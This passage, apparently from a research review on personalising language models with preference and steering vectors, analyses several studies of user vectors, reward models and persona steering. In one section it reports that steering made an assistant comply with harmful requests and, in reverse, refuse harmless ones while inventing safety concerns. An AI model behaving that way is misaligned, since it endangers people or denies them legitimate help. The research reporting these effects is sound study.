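Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each trait on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to express the trait as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplays, tweets, third-person narration, conditional sentences and a question-and-answer format were among the worst in both. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

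The way steering works may partly explain these failures. Adding the same vector at every token suits a formal tone, which affects the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, and a constant push towards it isn't timed to those words. Subbiah and colleagues also point out that the easiest traits to steer resemble things language models commonly do. A preference for unusual answers may therefore be harder to satisfy than a common preference.

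They then used vectors from short questions to steer summaries and emails. Many traits came through less clearly, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration weakened in both models, while the tweet style got stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since a different judge model scored the summaries and emails on a different scale. Even so, a steering strength that works for Ana's questions may not work for her emails.

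### Several traits at once

A real user has more than one preference, and steering handles combinations poorly. Subbiah and colleagues compared ways of applying two vectors together. "Loss" is the average drop in a trait's score compared with steering for that trait alone, and both scales run from 0 to 100:

| | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
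| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Subbiah and colleagues treat text that scores below 75 as somewhat incoherent. By that standard, only averaging the directions at equal length kept the text readable, but it often let one trait dominate the other. With four traits at once, most methods produced text that expressed the traits weakly or not at all.

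Part of this is explained by averaging, which gives each of n vectors only 1/n of the total strength. Subbiah and colleagues set that strength to twice the length of a typical vector, so with two traits, each contributed about one typical vector's length, and with four, about half that. This weaker steering also helps explain why the text became more coherent as they added traits. A higher strength might restore the traits, but it would need retuning for each number of traits.

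Other researchers are more optimistic. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* describes steering vectors as reusable parts that users can combine into complex personalities by adjusting their strengths, with no further training. Its evidence comes from a judge model and a questionnaire on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits that includes extraversion. *The Steerable Self* also found that adding vectors consistently moved Big Five traits up and down in small Llama models, raising the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Broad traits like these affect a whole answer, so steering may handle them better than specific requests, such as one for alliteration, parentheses and a movie reference in the opening line.

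### The same direction under different personas

An experiment on models' choices suggests that the meaning of v can depend on the character the model is playing. Descriptions of steering usually treat that meaning as fixed.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and had them choose one to complete. They computed a score for each task from many such choices, then trained a linear probe, wᵀx + b, to predict the score from the model's hidden state x at the end of the prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores computed from the model's choices.

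The vector w, which Gilg and colleagues call a "preference vector", represents preferences that the model expresses, not those of a user. They trained the probe on the model's default persona, the helpful assistant, and then used w as a steering vector under six other personas, each set by a prompt: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, a cruel villain, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

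For each pair of tasks, the researchers added the preference direction to the model's activations at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. Averaged over the six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when steered most strongly against it and about 95% of the time when steered most strongly towards it. Without steering, the rate would be 50%, because each task in a pair was tested in both roles. Even the villain persona chose the harmless task when the steering favoured it. In the default persona, a random direction of the same size had no effect.

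The result was different when the model wrote freely and the steering favoured no particular option. Under the villain prompt, adding the direction raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.1 to 4.9 on self-reflective questions. Under the default assistant, the same direction left the rating near its minimum of 1 at every strength. In one case, when someone asked what makes a meaningful life, the model refused to play the villain without steering, but with steering it answered in character and praised a betrayal "delivered with style".

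One explanation is that w represents something like "good by the current persona's standards". In the choice experiment, the researchers applied w to a particular task, and the model chose that task. In free writing, w wasn't tied to anything specific, so the model expressed its persona's values more strongly. The probe's scores fit this explanation, since they were higher for harmless answers than for harmful ones when Gemma played the assistant, and lower when it played the villain.

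Strong steering did affect the assistant, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering in the opposite direction made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify the refusals. A direction that appears to represent only liking can therefore interfere with a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues raise a related concern about user vectors, since some users may reward flattery or unwarranted confidence.

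None of these experiments tested a personal vector under several personas, so we don't know how the same vector would behave across them. This matters because companies often give their chatbots personas. If part of Ana's vector strengthens whatever traits suit the current persona, it could make a friendly tutor friendlier and a sarcastic one more sarcastic, though she asked for neither.

The findings may not extend to other models. In a small pilot with Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices better than in Gemma, but steering with it shifted choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. A direction can therefore predict a model's choices well but be nearly useless for changing them. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction w from Gemma's hidden states, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, so Gemma doesn't depend on that one direction to make its choices.

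How a persona is created also matters. Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's parameters instead of describing it in a prompt. A probe from the default assistant then barely predicted the sadist's choices, with a correlation of −0.10. A similar test on lightly fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had better results, so training a new character into a model doesn't always make earlier probes fail. But a developer who retrains a chatbot's personality can't assume that vectors computed beforehand will still work.

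## Whether the vector predicts what real individuals prefer

A system can compute a different vector for every user without learning anything useful about any of them. A user's vector is worth having only if it predicts their future choices better than a vector computed without their data. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users that researchers designed to have different preferences, and tests on real people have been less encouraging.

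### Own vector, shared vector, another person's vector

The decisive test is to set aside some of Ana's choices during training, then predict them with three vectors: her own, the population direction, and one fitted to another user, such as Ben. Held-out accuracy is the share of these choices that a vector predicts correctly.

Suppose the population direction predicts 65% of Ana's held-out choices. If her own vector and Ben's also predict 65% of them, neither contains anything specific to its owner that helps with prediction. If hers predicts 62% and Ben's predicts 55%, her vector contains information about her, but fitting it to a few choices has added more noise than information, so she would be better off with the population direction.

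The swap with Ben also helps test whether an advantage over a shared model comes from personalisation. Ana's vector might predict 68% of her choices, against 65% for a separately trained shared model, just because the personalised system has more parameters or a better training objective. If so, Ben's vector would also predict about 68% of Ana's choices, because it comes from the same system. Beating a shared model is therefore good evidence of personalisation only if the advantage disappears when users swap vectors.

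### Reward Basis Decomposition on real choices

Eldagla and colleagues ran these comparisons on real people's choices. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a shared average and a personal deviation. They used 200 annotators from Community Alignment who had judged answers in English, with a median of 225 pairs each, and 1,029 people from PRISM, with roughly a tenth as much data per person.

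On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the full method predicted 67%. Removing every user's deviation from the population direction changed the full method's accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, within the 0.19-point margin across training runs, so the whole improvement came from the population direction. On both datasets, a person's own vector predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's vector did.

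The method penalises large deviations, which might have suppressed real differences between users. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths for this penalty, including zero, and the deviations never improved predictions. They also didn't improve predictions for the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs each. With a single basis function, a user whose total weight is negative gets the reverse of everyone else's predictions. This happened in only 13 of 1,000 fits, so people whose tastes are the exact opposite of the majority's seem to be rare in this data.

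A compact vector should be most useful for new users, because the system has little other information about them. The researchers trained on 140 annotators, froze the basis functions and average weights, and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60. The population direction predicted 66.6% of the new annotators' choices without any fitting to their data.

| Pairs used to fit the new user | Accuracy after fitting | Change from the population direction (percentage points) |
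|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss at five pairs is within the noise, so it doesn't show that fitting does harm. But fitting never helped, even with 50 pairs, which is more than most people would be willing to supply before using a chatbot.

### Preferences that the researchers planted

A method may find no individual differences because it is bad at detecting them, so Eldagla and colleagues checked for this with their 60 artificial users, who often disagreed about the same answers. On one split of that data, a user's own direction predicted 91% of held-out choices, while the population direction predicted 52%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's, compared with a difference of about zero for real people.

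They also planted a preference in PRISM's own data. They picked a direction in the embedding space and removed any preference the real pairs already showed along it. They then divided the users into two groups and added a signal that made one group favour the direction and the other oppose it. With 15 pairs per user, a person's own direction predicted 88% of choices and the population direction 57%. Without the planted signal, the figures were 54% and 57%. So a few choices can be enough to recover a preference if it is strong enough.

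The planted preference was very strong, though. The weaker of the two signals tested was half as long as the typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If real differences were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, their typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, so the planted signal would be about 32 times larger. Real differences aren't spread that evenly, but the comparison suggests that the method could pass this test and still miss an ordinary preference, such as one for shorter answers. Eldagla and colleagues accept that the real data may contain weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings encode differently.

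### The error in LoRe's results

Their results look worse than earlier ones partly because they found a mistake in LoRe's published code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer by its lack of brackets.

Testing on held-out data didn't reveal the problem, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers identically, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model's. LoRe's developers told them privately that the preprocessing error had affected the published accuracies.

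The researchers also corrected a fault in LoRe's optional penalty, which is meant to keep its basis functions close to the direction the pretrained model uses to score answers. The code had loaded the wrong part of the network, so the penalty pulled the functions towards an arbitrary column of numbers from an internal layer.

LoRe may still work on suitable data, since neither mistake is a flaw in the idea behind it. Swapping users' vectors would probably have exposed the formatting error at once. The brackets marked the rejected response for every user, so all the basis functions converged on the direction that detects brackets. Ben's weights would therefore have predicted Ana's choices almost perfectly.

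On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, below the pretrained model's 64%. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of new ones. LoRe had apparently memorised its training pairs. With a single basis function, which leaves little room for memorising, it almost matched the pretrained model. A personalised method can therefore do worse than a shared one because it overfits, whether or not its users' preferences differ.

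### Giving users someone else's parameters

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tried the swap on several methods in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. For each case, a language model wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google, and each method chose one. The researchers scored the choice by its overlap with what the user had written, using ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

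The methods included VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe. Each learned about a user from up to eight of that user's past interactions. On the Amazon data, these four scored from 0.250 (LoRe) to 0.263 (VPL). When the researchers gave each user the parameters or examples of a different user, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008 on any of the three datasets. Scores differed much more between methods than between using the right user's information and using another user's.

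Ma and colleagues also trained a small ranking network that has no parameters for individual users and uses no labelled comparisons from them. It matched VPL and did better than the other three personalised methods. The personalised methods had apparently learned to recognise good explanations in general, which is useful, but had learned little about what any one user prefers.

However, the test's design made an effect harder to find. The language model had read a summary of the user before writing, so all 64 explanations were already personalised to some extent, which left less for the vector to add. The "preferences" were also calculated from word overlap, and users were not asked which explanation they liked. The result is good evidence that a preference vector adds little for this task when the prompt already includes a user profile, but weaker evidence about what the vector can do without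 one.

### PReF's study with human raters

The best-known favourable result from real people comes from PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, and asked each to compare 30 pairs of answers. The system used the first 15 comparisons to fit the participant's weights and the other 15 to test them. During the fitting, it chose each question based on the participant's earlier replies. Participants didn't know when the testing began.

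Each test pair contained GPT-4o's usual response and a personalised one. To produce the personalised response, GPT-4o revised its usual response in many styles, such as formal and concise, and the system picked the revision that scored highest under the participant's weights. Participants preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

This shows that people liked the system's answers better, but not that the reason was the use of their own weights. The study didn't include answers chosen with the participants' average weights or with another participant's. A revised answer may be better than a first draft for any reader. The participants were also similar in age, education and occupation, so one set of weights might have suited most of them. Some preferred the personalised answer nearly every time, while others were almost indifferent.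 Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may have missed what the indifferent participants cared about, but the same pattern would appear if everyone received similar revisions and only some people liked them.

In other experiments, PReF's answers won more often than those from a shared reward model, by about 10 percentage points on the PRISM-based data and over 25 points on data with artificial users. However, GPT-4o simulated the users in both cases. The study with real people did not include a shared reward model, so these experiments don't show whether PReF predicts real people's choices better than a shared model does.

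### Variational Reward Factorization's gains

Lee and colleagues did compare their method, VRF, with a shared reward model on real people's choices. Besides PRISM, they used 40 annotators from TL;DR, a collection of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. These are the average accuracies for training users and new users:

| | PRISM | TL;DR, 150 training pairs per user |
|---|---|---|
| Single shared reward | 60.1% | 60.9% |
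| VPL | 59.2% | 57.7% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| LoRe | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| VRF | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| VRF trained with the ordinary loss | 58.2% | 61.1% |

VRF gained 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR, each less than half of its gain on PersonalLLM's most varied simulated users. The PRISM gain is larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably real. The other methods stayed within about a point of the shared reward, except for VPL on TL;DR, which did clearly worse.

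It is unclear whether VRF's gain comes from knowing the individual. The last row of the table shows results with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in place of VRF's special loss, which moves predictions towards 50% when the basis functions disagree. This version keeps the user vectors but does worse than the shared reward on PRISM. The special loss could be helping the system use its vectors, or it could just be stopping the model from learning too much from ambiguous comparisons, which would improve predictions for everybody.

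For new PRISM users, VRF's lead over PAL, the next-best method, was largest when each user had supplied only one comparison. If VRF were better at learning individual tastes, its lead would normally grow as users supplied more comparisons. Lee and colleagues explain that shared basis functions compensate for scarce data. That is reasonable, but it again means that much of the benefit comes from what users have in common.

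VRF's probabilities were also more trustworthy. On PRISM, the shared model's average prediction loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time, because it often assigned a high probability to the wrong response. VRF's loss was 0.635. Moving an overconfident model's probabilities closer to 50% lowers this loss even if the model has no information about the user. Lee and colleagues didn't test VRF with swapped vectors or with everyone's weights set to the average. Either test would show how much of VRF's advantage comes from fitting the individual user.

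### Why the personal part adds so little

The simplest explanation is that people mostly agree about the answers in these datasets. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%). But this shows only that large groups agree on average, and the people within each group can still differ widely.

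Zhang and colleagues found considerable disagreement between people when the options were different enough. They surveyed 15,000 people, chosen to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, with four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers by hand, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Most of the requests concerned one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey: religious and traditional values against secular and rational ones, and economic and physical security against self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned each way on both contrasts.

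Some of that spread would appear even if people had no stable values. If the requests were split evenly between the two contrasts, each person's score on one of them rests on about seven choices at most, so someone who picked among the three selected answers at random would often score noticeably to one side of the middle. The survey shows that people choose differently from one another, but fitting a vector to a person also requires that person to choose consistently.

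The same paper gives a good reason to expect little from PRISM in particular. Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's requests to 21 language models and found that the models' English answers almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

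They then tested whether such uniform answers prevent a system from learning someone's values. For each of PRISM's opening questions, a judge model chose the answer closer to one particular value, as a perfectly consistent user would. Fine-tuning on these choices barely moved a model towards that value, and its answers beat the original model's only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on choices between deliberately varied answers to the same questions won about 70% to 90% of the time. The choices of a deeply religious PRISM participant may therefore contain almost no evidence of their faith.

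This explanation works less well for Community Alignment, which was built with varied answers to avoid this problem, and where personal deviations still didn't help. But Eldagla and colleagues kept only the English part of the data, about a third of it, which probably removed much of the cultural variety. Their null result doesn't rule out larger differences between, for example, Hindi and Italian speakers.

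A shortage of choices is also more plausible for PRISM than for Community Alignment. But even in Community Alignment, 225 pairs may overstate how much information the system has about a person. Picking one answer out of four produces three pairs, so 225 pairs could represent only about 75 decisions. The researchers also held out two fifths of the conversation turns for tuning and testing. The remaining decisions might be too few to detect a subtle taste, especially if people choose as inconsistently as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, a reward model trained only on one user's choices needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy. Sharing basis functions across users is supposed to reduce that number, but it can do so only if the functions include the qualities on which people differ.

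The embeddings could also be the cause. They came from a reward model trained to judge general quality, and that training doesn't encourage keeping details that matter only to some readers. The planted preferences can't test this because the researchers put them directly into the embeddings. VRF trains its language model along with the rest of the system, which might explain why it found a gain and Reward Basis Decomposition didn't. But when Lee and colleagues switched from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, VRF's accuracy on PRISM rose by only 0.7 points.

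Uniform answers and scarce data probably explain much of the failure on PRISM. On Community Alignment, it seems more likely that individual differences are small compared with shared tastes and noise, or that the embeddings don't capture them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to ask the same people to judge the same varied answers more than once. If Ana reversed a third of her choices the second time, no vector could predict them much better than the population direction already does.

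### The difficulty of judging personalisation

A model may score highly even on a test made for personalisation without knowing anything about the person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), whose group also ran the swap study, built such a test in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to each question that covered those points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's needs on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers that covered the points averaged about 4.9, and those that avoided them averaged about 1.5.

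Reward models given no information about the user still did far better than chance. The best, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individuals want and what people generally consider a good answer. The ratings support this explanation. Both kinds of answer scored well for general quality, but the wrong ones were rated somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 against nearly 5.0 for questions about society and culture. A score of 75% on this benchmark therefore wouldn't show that a personalised system had benefited from information about the user.

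The reward models became less accurate when given the user's past questions. Their accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. The questions contained useful information, but the reward models couldn't extract it directly. VPL reached 58% to 67% accuracy and PAL only about 50%, but the researchers had to adapt both methods to a benchmark with one question per user, which neither was designed for.

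Better accuracy on comparisons also may not lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a small language model, and had another model judge whether the chosen answers covered what the user wanted. They ranked the reward models by these judgments and compared that ranking with the one by benchmark accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26. It was 0.37 when they used the reward models for training instead of selection. For an earlier benchmark based on PRISM, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily arise by chance, though Ma and colleagues present their result as a clear improvement. A gain of one or two points in predicting PRISM choices, such as VRF's, is weak evidence that Ana would notice any difference in the answers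 she gets.

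## Minority preferences and preferences that depend on context

The accuracies in these tests are averages over users, so they can stay high even when a system gets a few people entirely wrong. They can also hide errors that occur only in some contexts, since the same person may want different things at work and at home. In both cases, the vector has to capture a pattern that appears in only part of the data, and learning that pattern may do little to lower the training loss.

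### What a small group is worth in training

Suppose Ana belongs to a majority that always picks the short answer, while Ben belongs to a minority that always picks the long one. The minority makes up a share p of users. The best a shared reward model can do is give the short answer a probability of 1 − p every time. Its average loss per comparison is then

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is the entropy of the split, measured in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A system that could identify each user's group would predict every choice and reduce the loss to zero, so knowing the groups saves at most H(p).

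| Minority's share of users | Accuracy of a shared reward | Largest possible saving per comparison | Loss on each of Ben's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.06 | 4.61 |

A shared reward fits Ben worse as his group shrinks, because the model assigns a higher probability to him picking the short answer. But the average loss falls, because there are fewer people like him. If the two groups disagree on only a fifth of comparisons, the largest possible reduction in that loss is a fifth as big.

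A penalty on differences between users can cancel this saving. In the earlier VPL example, the penalty for separating Ana's vector from Ben's was 0.82 per user at β = 1. Suppose training applies this penalty once per user, whatever the group sizes. Separating the vectors then lowers the total loss only if each user supplies at least 2 comparisons for an even split, 3 for a 10% minority and 15 for a 1% minority. With fewer comparisons, the loss is lower when everyone has the same vector, as in posterior collapse. Reducing β to 0.1 lowers the minimum for the 1% minority to 2 comparisons per user.

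Ben needs fewer comparisons if the system can change his vector without changing the majority's, as methods that add a personal deviation δ to a shared average can. Suppose the answers in each pair differ by 1 on brevity, and the pooled data has set the shared weight on brevity to ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the minority's share of users. That weight is 2.2 for a 10% minority and 4.6 for a 1% minority. Ben's deviation must cancel it before the model predicts that he will pick the long answer. When the prediction is 50/50, each of his choices pushes the deviation further with a strength of ½, while a penalty of δ²/2 pulls it back with a strength equal to the shared weight. Ben therefore needs 5 comparisons if his group is 10% of users, and 10 if it is 1%.

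Once the system has learned that people differ over length, a rare preference is only modestly harder to capture. Learning that difference from a small minority is harder, because the shared basis functions are learned from everyone's choices. At PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person, a 1% minority would supply only about 285 comparisons in total, while a single LoRe basis function has 4,096 entries.

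Developers can also give the minority's choices more weight. Counting each of Ben's choices 9 times for a 10% minority, or 99 times for a 1% minority, raises the largest possible reduction in loss back to 0.69. But this also multiplies the effect of the minority's careless clicks, and the developer must know who belongs to the minority, which is often what the system is supposed to find out. If the system still fails to separate the groups, the reweighted model predicts 50/50 for everybody, which helps Ben a little and makes the answers worse for most users.

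In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for K groups that share one Bradley–Terry model. The model's loss is at least 2ρK·Var plus an entropy term, where ρ is the smallest group's share and Var is the variance between the groups' choice probabilities. For Ana's and Ben's groups, 2ρK·Var equals p, so it also shrinks as the minority gets smaller. However, the published theorem averages each group's probabilities over pairs of answers before taking the variance. If both answers in a pair come independently from the same language model, that average is 50% for every group, whatever the group prefers, and the variance is zero. The bound is informative when applied to one pair of answers at a time.

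### A hidden component in moral choices

Even a fairly large minority can be invisible in an overall ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found a possible example in data from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a runaway self-driving car should kill. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models to choices among 50 kinds of people. For each comparison, one of the mixture's rankings is drawn at random, with probability equal to its share, and the choice then follows the Bradley–Terry model for that ranking or, some of the time, a coin toss.

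This method doesn't require records of who made which choice, because pooled data can contain evidence of a mixture of rankings. Suppose three voters rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Together they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. This cycle can come from pooling three consistent rankings, but not from any single set of rewards.

The human choices split into three components. In the largest, which covers 59% of comparisons, people broadly spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. In another, which covers 26%, they spare doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% follow a ranking unrelated to protecting the vulnerable. If 26% of people always chose the opposite of everyone else, identifying them would reduce prediction loss by up to 0.57 nats per comparison, so a personalised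 system would have a strong incentive to do it.

But the percentages refer to comparisons, not people. A quarter of respondents might always favour people of high status, or every respondent might do so in a quarter of the dilemmas. The mixture doesn't distinguish these cases, because it draws a new ranking for each comparison. In the first case each person needs their own vector, but in the second a single vector per person would fail for everybody.

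It is also uncertain whether each component represents a moral outlook. Chawla and colleagues mainly study choices made by language models, but they also found several components in some models' answers to factual questions. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 American cities by population, Denver came third in two components and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about the city's size. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the components and that correlated errors could produce similar patterns. In the human data, a ranking that reverses the majority's could partly come from respondents who misread which choice would spare whom.

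### Models that default to popular tastes

A model may answer as if an unusual user wanted what most people want, even when it has a description of that user's tastes. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) calls this group preference collapse. The paper studies models that answer questions about images, such as whether the activity in a picture suits a particular user. It uses 50 users with stated preferences in entertainment, fashion, lifestyle, shopping and travel.

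Their collapse score uses yes/no questions about things outside the user's preferences, so the right answer is always no. A yes counts as collapse if the thing in the question is more popular among the 50 users than a preference this user holds in the same area. Suppose four users including Ana like bouldering, twelve like yoga and two like fencing. Answering that Ana would like yoga counts as collapse, while answering that she would like fencing is an ordinary error. The score is the number of collapse errors divided by the number of these questions.

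For the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning on all the users' data reduced collapse from 62% to 34%, even though both versions had the user's preferences in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues' own method, PrefMoE, reduced it to 12% and raised accuracy on preference questions from the fine-tuned model's 44% to 67%. They also broke the collapse score down by how many users liked the thing in the question:

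| | At most 4 users | 5 to 8 users | At least 9 users | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.2% | 61.0% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 33.8% | 37.9% | 34.3% |
| PrefMoE | 10.5% | 11.8% | 15.7% | 12.3% |

This breakdown doesn't show that people with rarer tastes have more collapse, because it sorts questions by the popularity of the thing asked about, not by how rare the user's own taste is. Some of the increase from left to right also comes from the definition of collapse. Yoga is more popular than most users' own preferences, so nearly every wrong "yes" about yoga counts as collapse, whereas many wrong answers about fencing don't.

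A different breakdown gives better evidence that people with minority preferences get worse results. When Lyu and colleagues sorted results by how common the preference was, the fine-tuned model got 28% right for rare preferences and 50% for common ones. PrefMoE scored 53% and 73%, which improved results for both groups but only narrowed the gap from 22 points to 20. Among the fine-tuned model's errors on rare preferences, 84% counted as collapse. That figure is hard to interpret because most alternatives to a rare preference are more popular.

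PrefMoE represents each user by personal offsets from shared prototypes, much like Eldagla and colleagues' deviations from a population average. It also multiplies part of the loss by (1 − ρ)^η, where ρ is how common a preference is and η sets the strength of the adjustment. At η = 1, a preference held by 10% of users counts nine times as much as one held by 90%. Adding this reweighted loss raised preference accuracy from 57% to 61% but lowered the collapse score only from 33.3% to 32.9%. Collapse fell further when the researchers added artificial users with new combinations of preferences (to 22.8%) and penalised overlap between a user's offsets in different areas (to 14.6%). Reweighting alone may therefore do little to stop a model from defaulting to popular tastes.

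All 50 users appeared in the training data and stated their preferences explicitly. The study tests whether a model acts on a stated minority preference, which is easier than inferring one from a few choices.

### One person in two situations

Conflicting choices can also come from one person. Suppose 70% of Ana's questions are about work, for which she always wants short answers, and the rest are about gardening, for which she always wants detailed ones. If the answers in each pair differ by 1 on brevity, the best single weight for her is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which predicts that she picks the short answer 70% of the time. The system therefore ranks the short answer first on every question, so it gets all her gardening questions wrong.

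More data wouldn't help, because a thousand comparisons in the same proportions would give the same weight. From that weight, a developer would conclude that Ana has a mild, rather inconsistent taste for brevity, although she is perfectly consistent. Taking the topic into account would save 0.61 nats per comparison, nearly as much as distinguishing two equal groups of users would.

Ana can use the same vector for every topic if the features depend on the topic. Let b be an answer's brevity. One feature could equal b for work questions and 0 otherwise, and another could equal b for gardening questions and 0 otherwise. Fixed weights of 2 and −2 on these features then predict all her choices. A reward model reads both the prompt and the answer, so its basis functions can include such features. A feature that depends only on the prompt would be useless, because it has the same value for both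 answers and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula.

A fixed vector can handle changing wishes if the prompt reveals the situation, the model has learned the right combination of topic and quality, and the user has made enough choices to fit the weights. If nearly everyone wants brief answers about work, the system can learn that from the whole population. Patterns peculiar to Ana are harder to learn because six qualities across ten topics would require 60 weights, about three times the number of comparisons the median PRISM participant supplied. If weights must be non-negative, her dislike of brief gardening advice would also require an additional basis function. The system also can't infer from a question about tomato leaves that she is in a hurry today.

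### Looking up preferences by topic

A system can look up what the user wanted when they last asked something similar, instead of fitting weights for every topic. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) does this with 42 named attributes, such as formal, concise, empathetic and analytic. For each of a user's past comparisons, it looks for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most raise the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It picks them one at a time, which takes 123 evaluations instead of the 11,480 needed to try every set of three. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the most similar past prompt and adds the attributes stored with it. A new gardening question from Ana would use the attributes from an earlier gardening question.

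Yu and colleagues support this design with a theorem. They assume that every prompt has a numerical representation that scatters around the centre of its topic. An average over all of a user's prompts lands somewhere between the topics, and collecting more prompts doesn't move it closer to the right one. The expected squared distance from the centre of topic j is

- ‖μ̄ − μ_j‖² + v/m when averaging all m prompts, and
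- at most dσ²/n_j + 4δr² when averaging each topic separately.

Here μ_j is the centre of topic j, μ̄ is the average of the centres weighted by how often the user raises each topic, and v is the average variance within topics. d is the number of dimensions, σ is the scatter in each dimension, n_j is the number of past prompts on topic j, r is the smallest distance between topics, and δ is an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong topic.

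If Ana's work questions centre on +1 and her gardening questions on −1, the average of all her prompts tends towards 0.4. The squared distance from 0.4 to the centre of her work questions is 0.36, and to the centre of her gardening questions 1.96, however many questions she asks. With a scatter of 0.5, averaging 14 work questions and 6 gardening questions separately gives squared errors of about 0.02 and 0.04, if the system recognises the topics. The theorem therefore requires topics that are far apart compared with the scatter, and enough past prompts on each.

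The theorem describes where prompts lie, so it shows that retrieval can find the right topic, but not that a person's preferences follow the topic. EXACT also copies attributes from one past prompt, whereas the theorem averages over many, so a single careless choice by Ana could set the style of her next answer.

Yu and colleagues give examples of people whose tastes appear to change between prompts. One person preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but prose for last-minute exam revision. However, the rejected lasagne answer contained no recipe, only a remark that there are many great ones, so the person may have chosen the numbered steps because they included a recipe. Two choices are too few to tell whether the person's taste changed or the answers differed in quality.

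On PRISM, EXACT predicted held-out choices better than both a model with the user's past choices in its prompt and Drift, a method that gives each user one fixed set of attribute weights:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices in the prompt | 57.2% | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| Drift | 59.0% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| EXACT | 66.6% | 65.9% | 66.4% |

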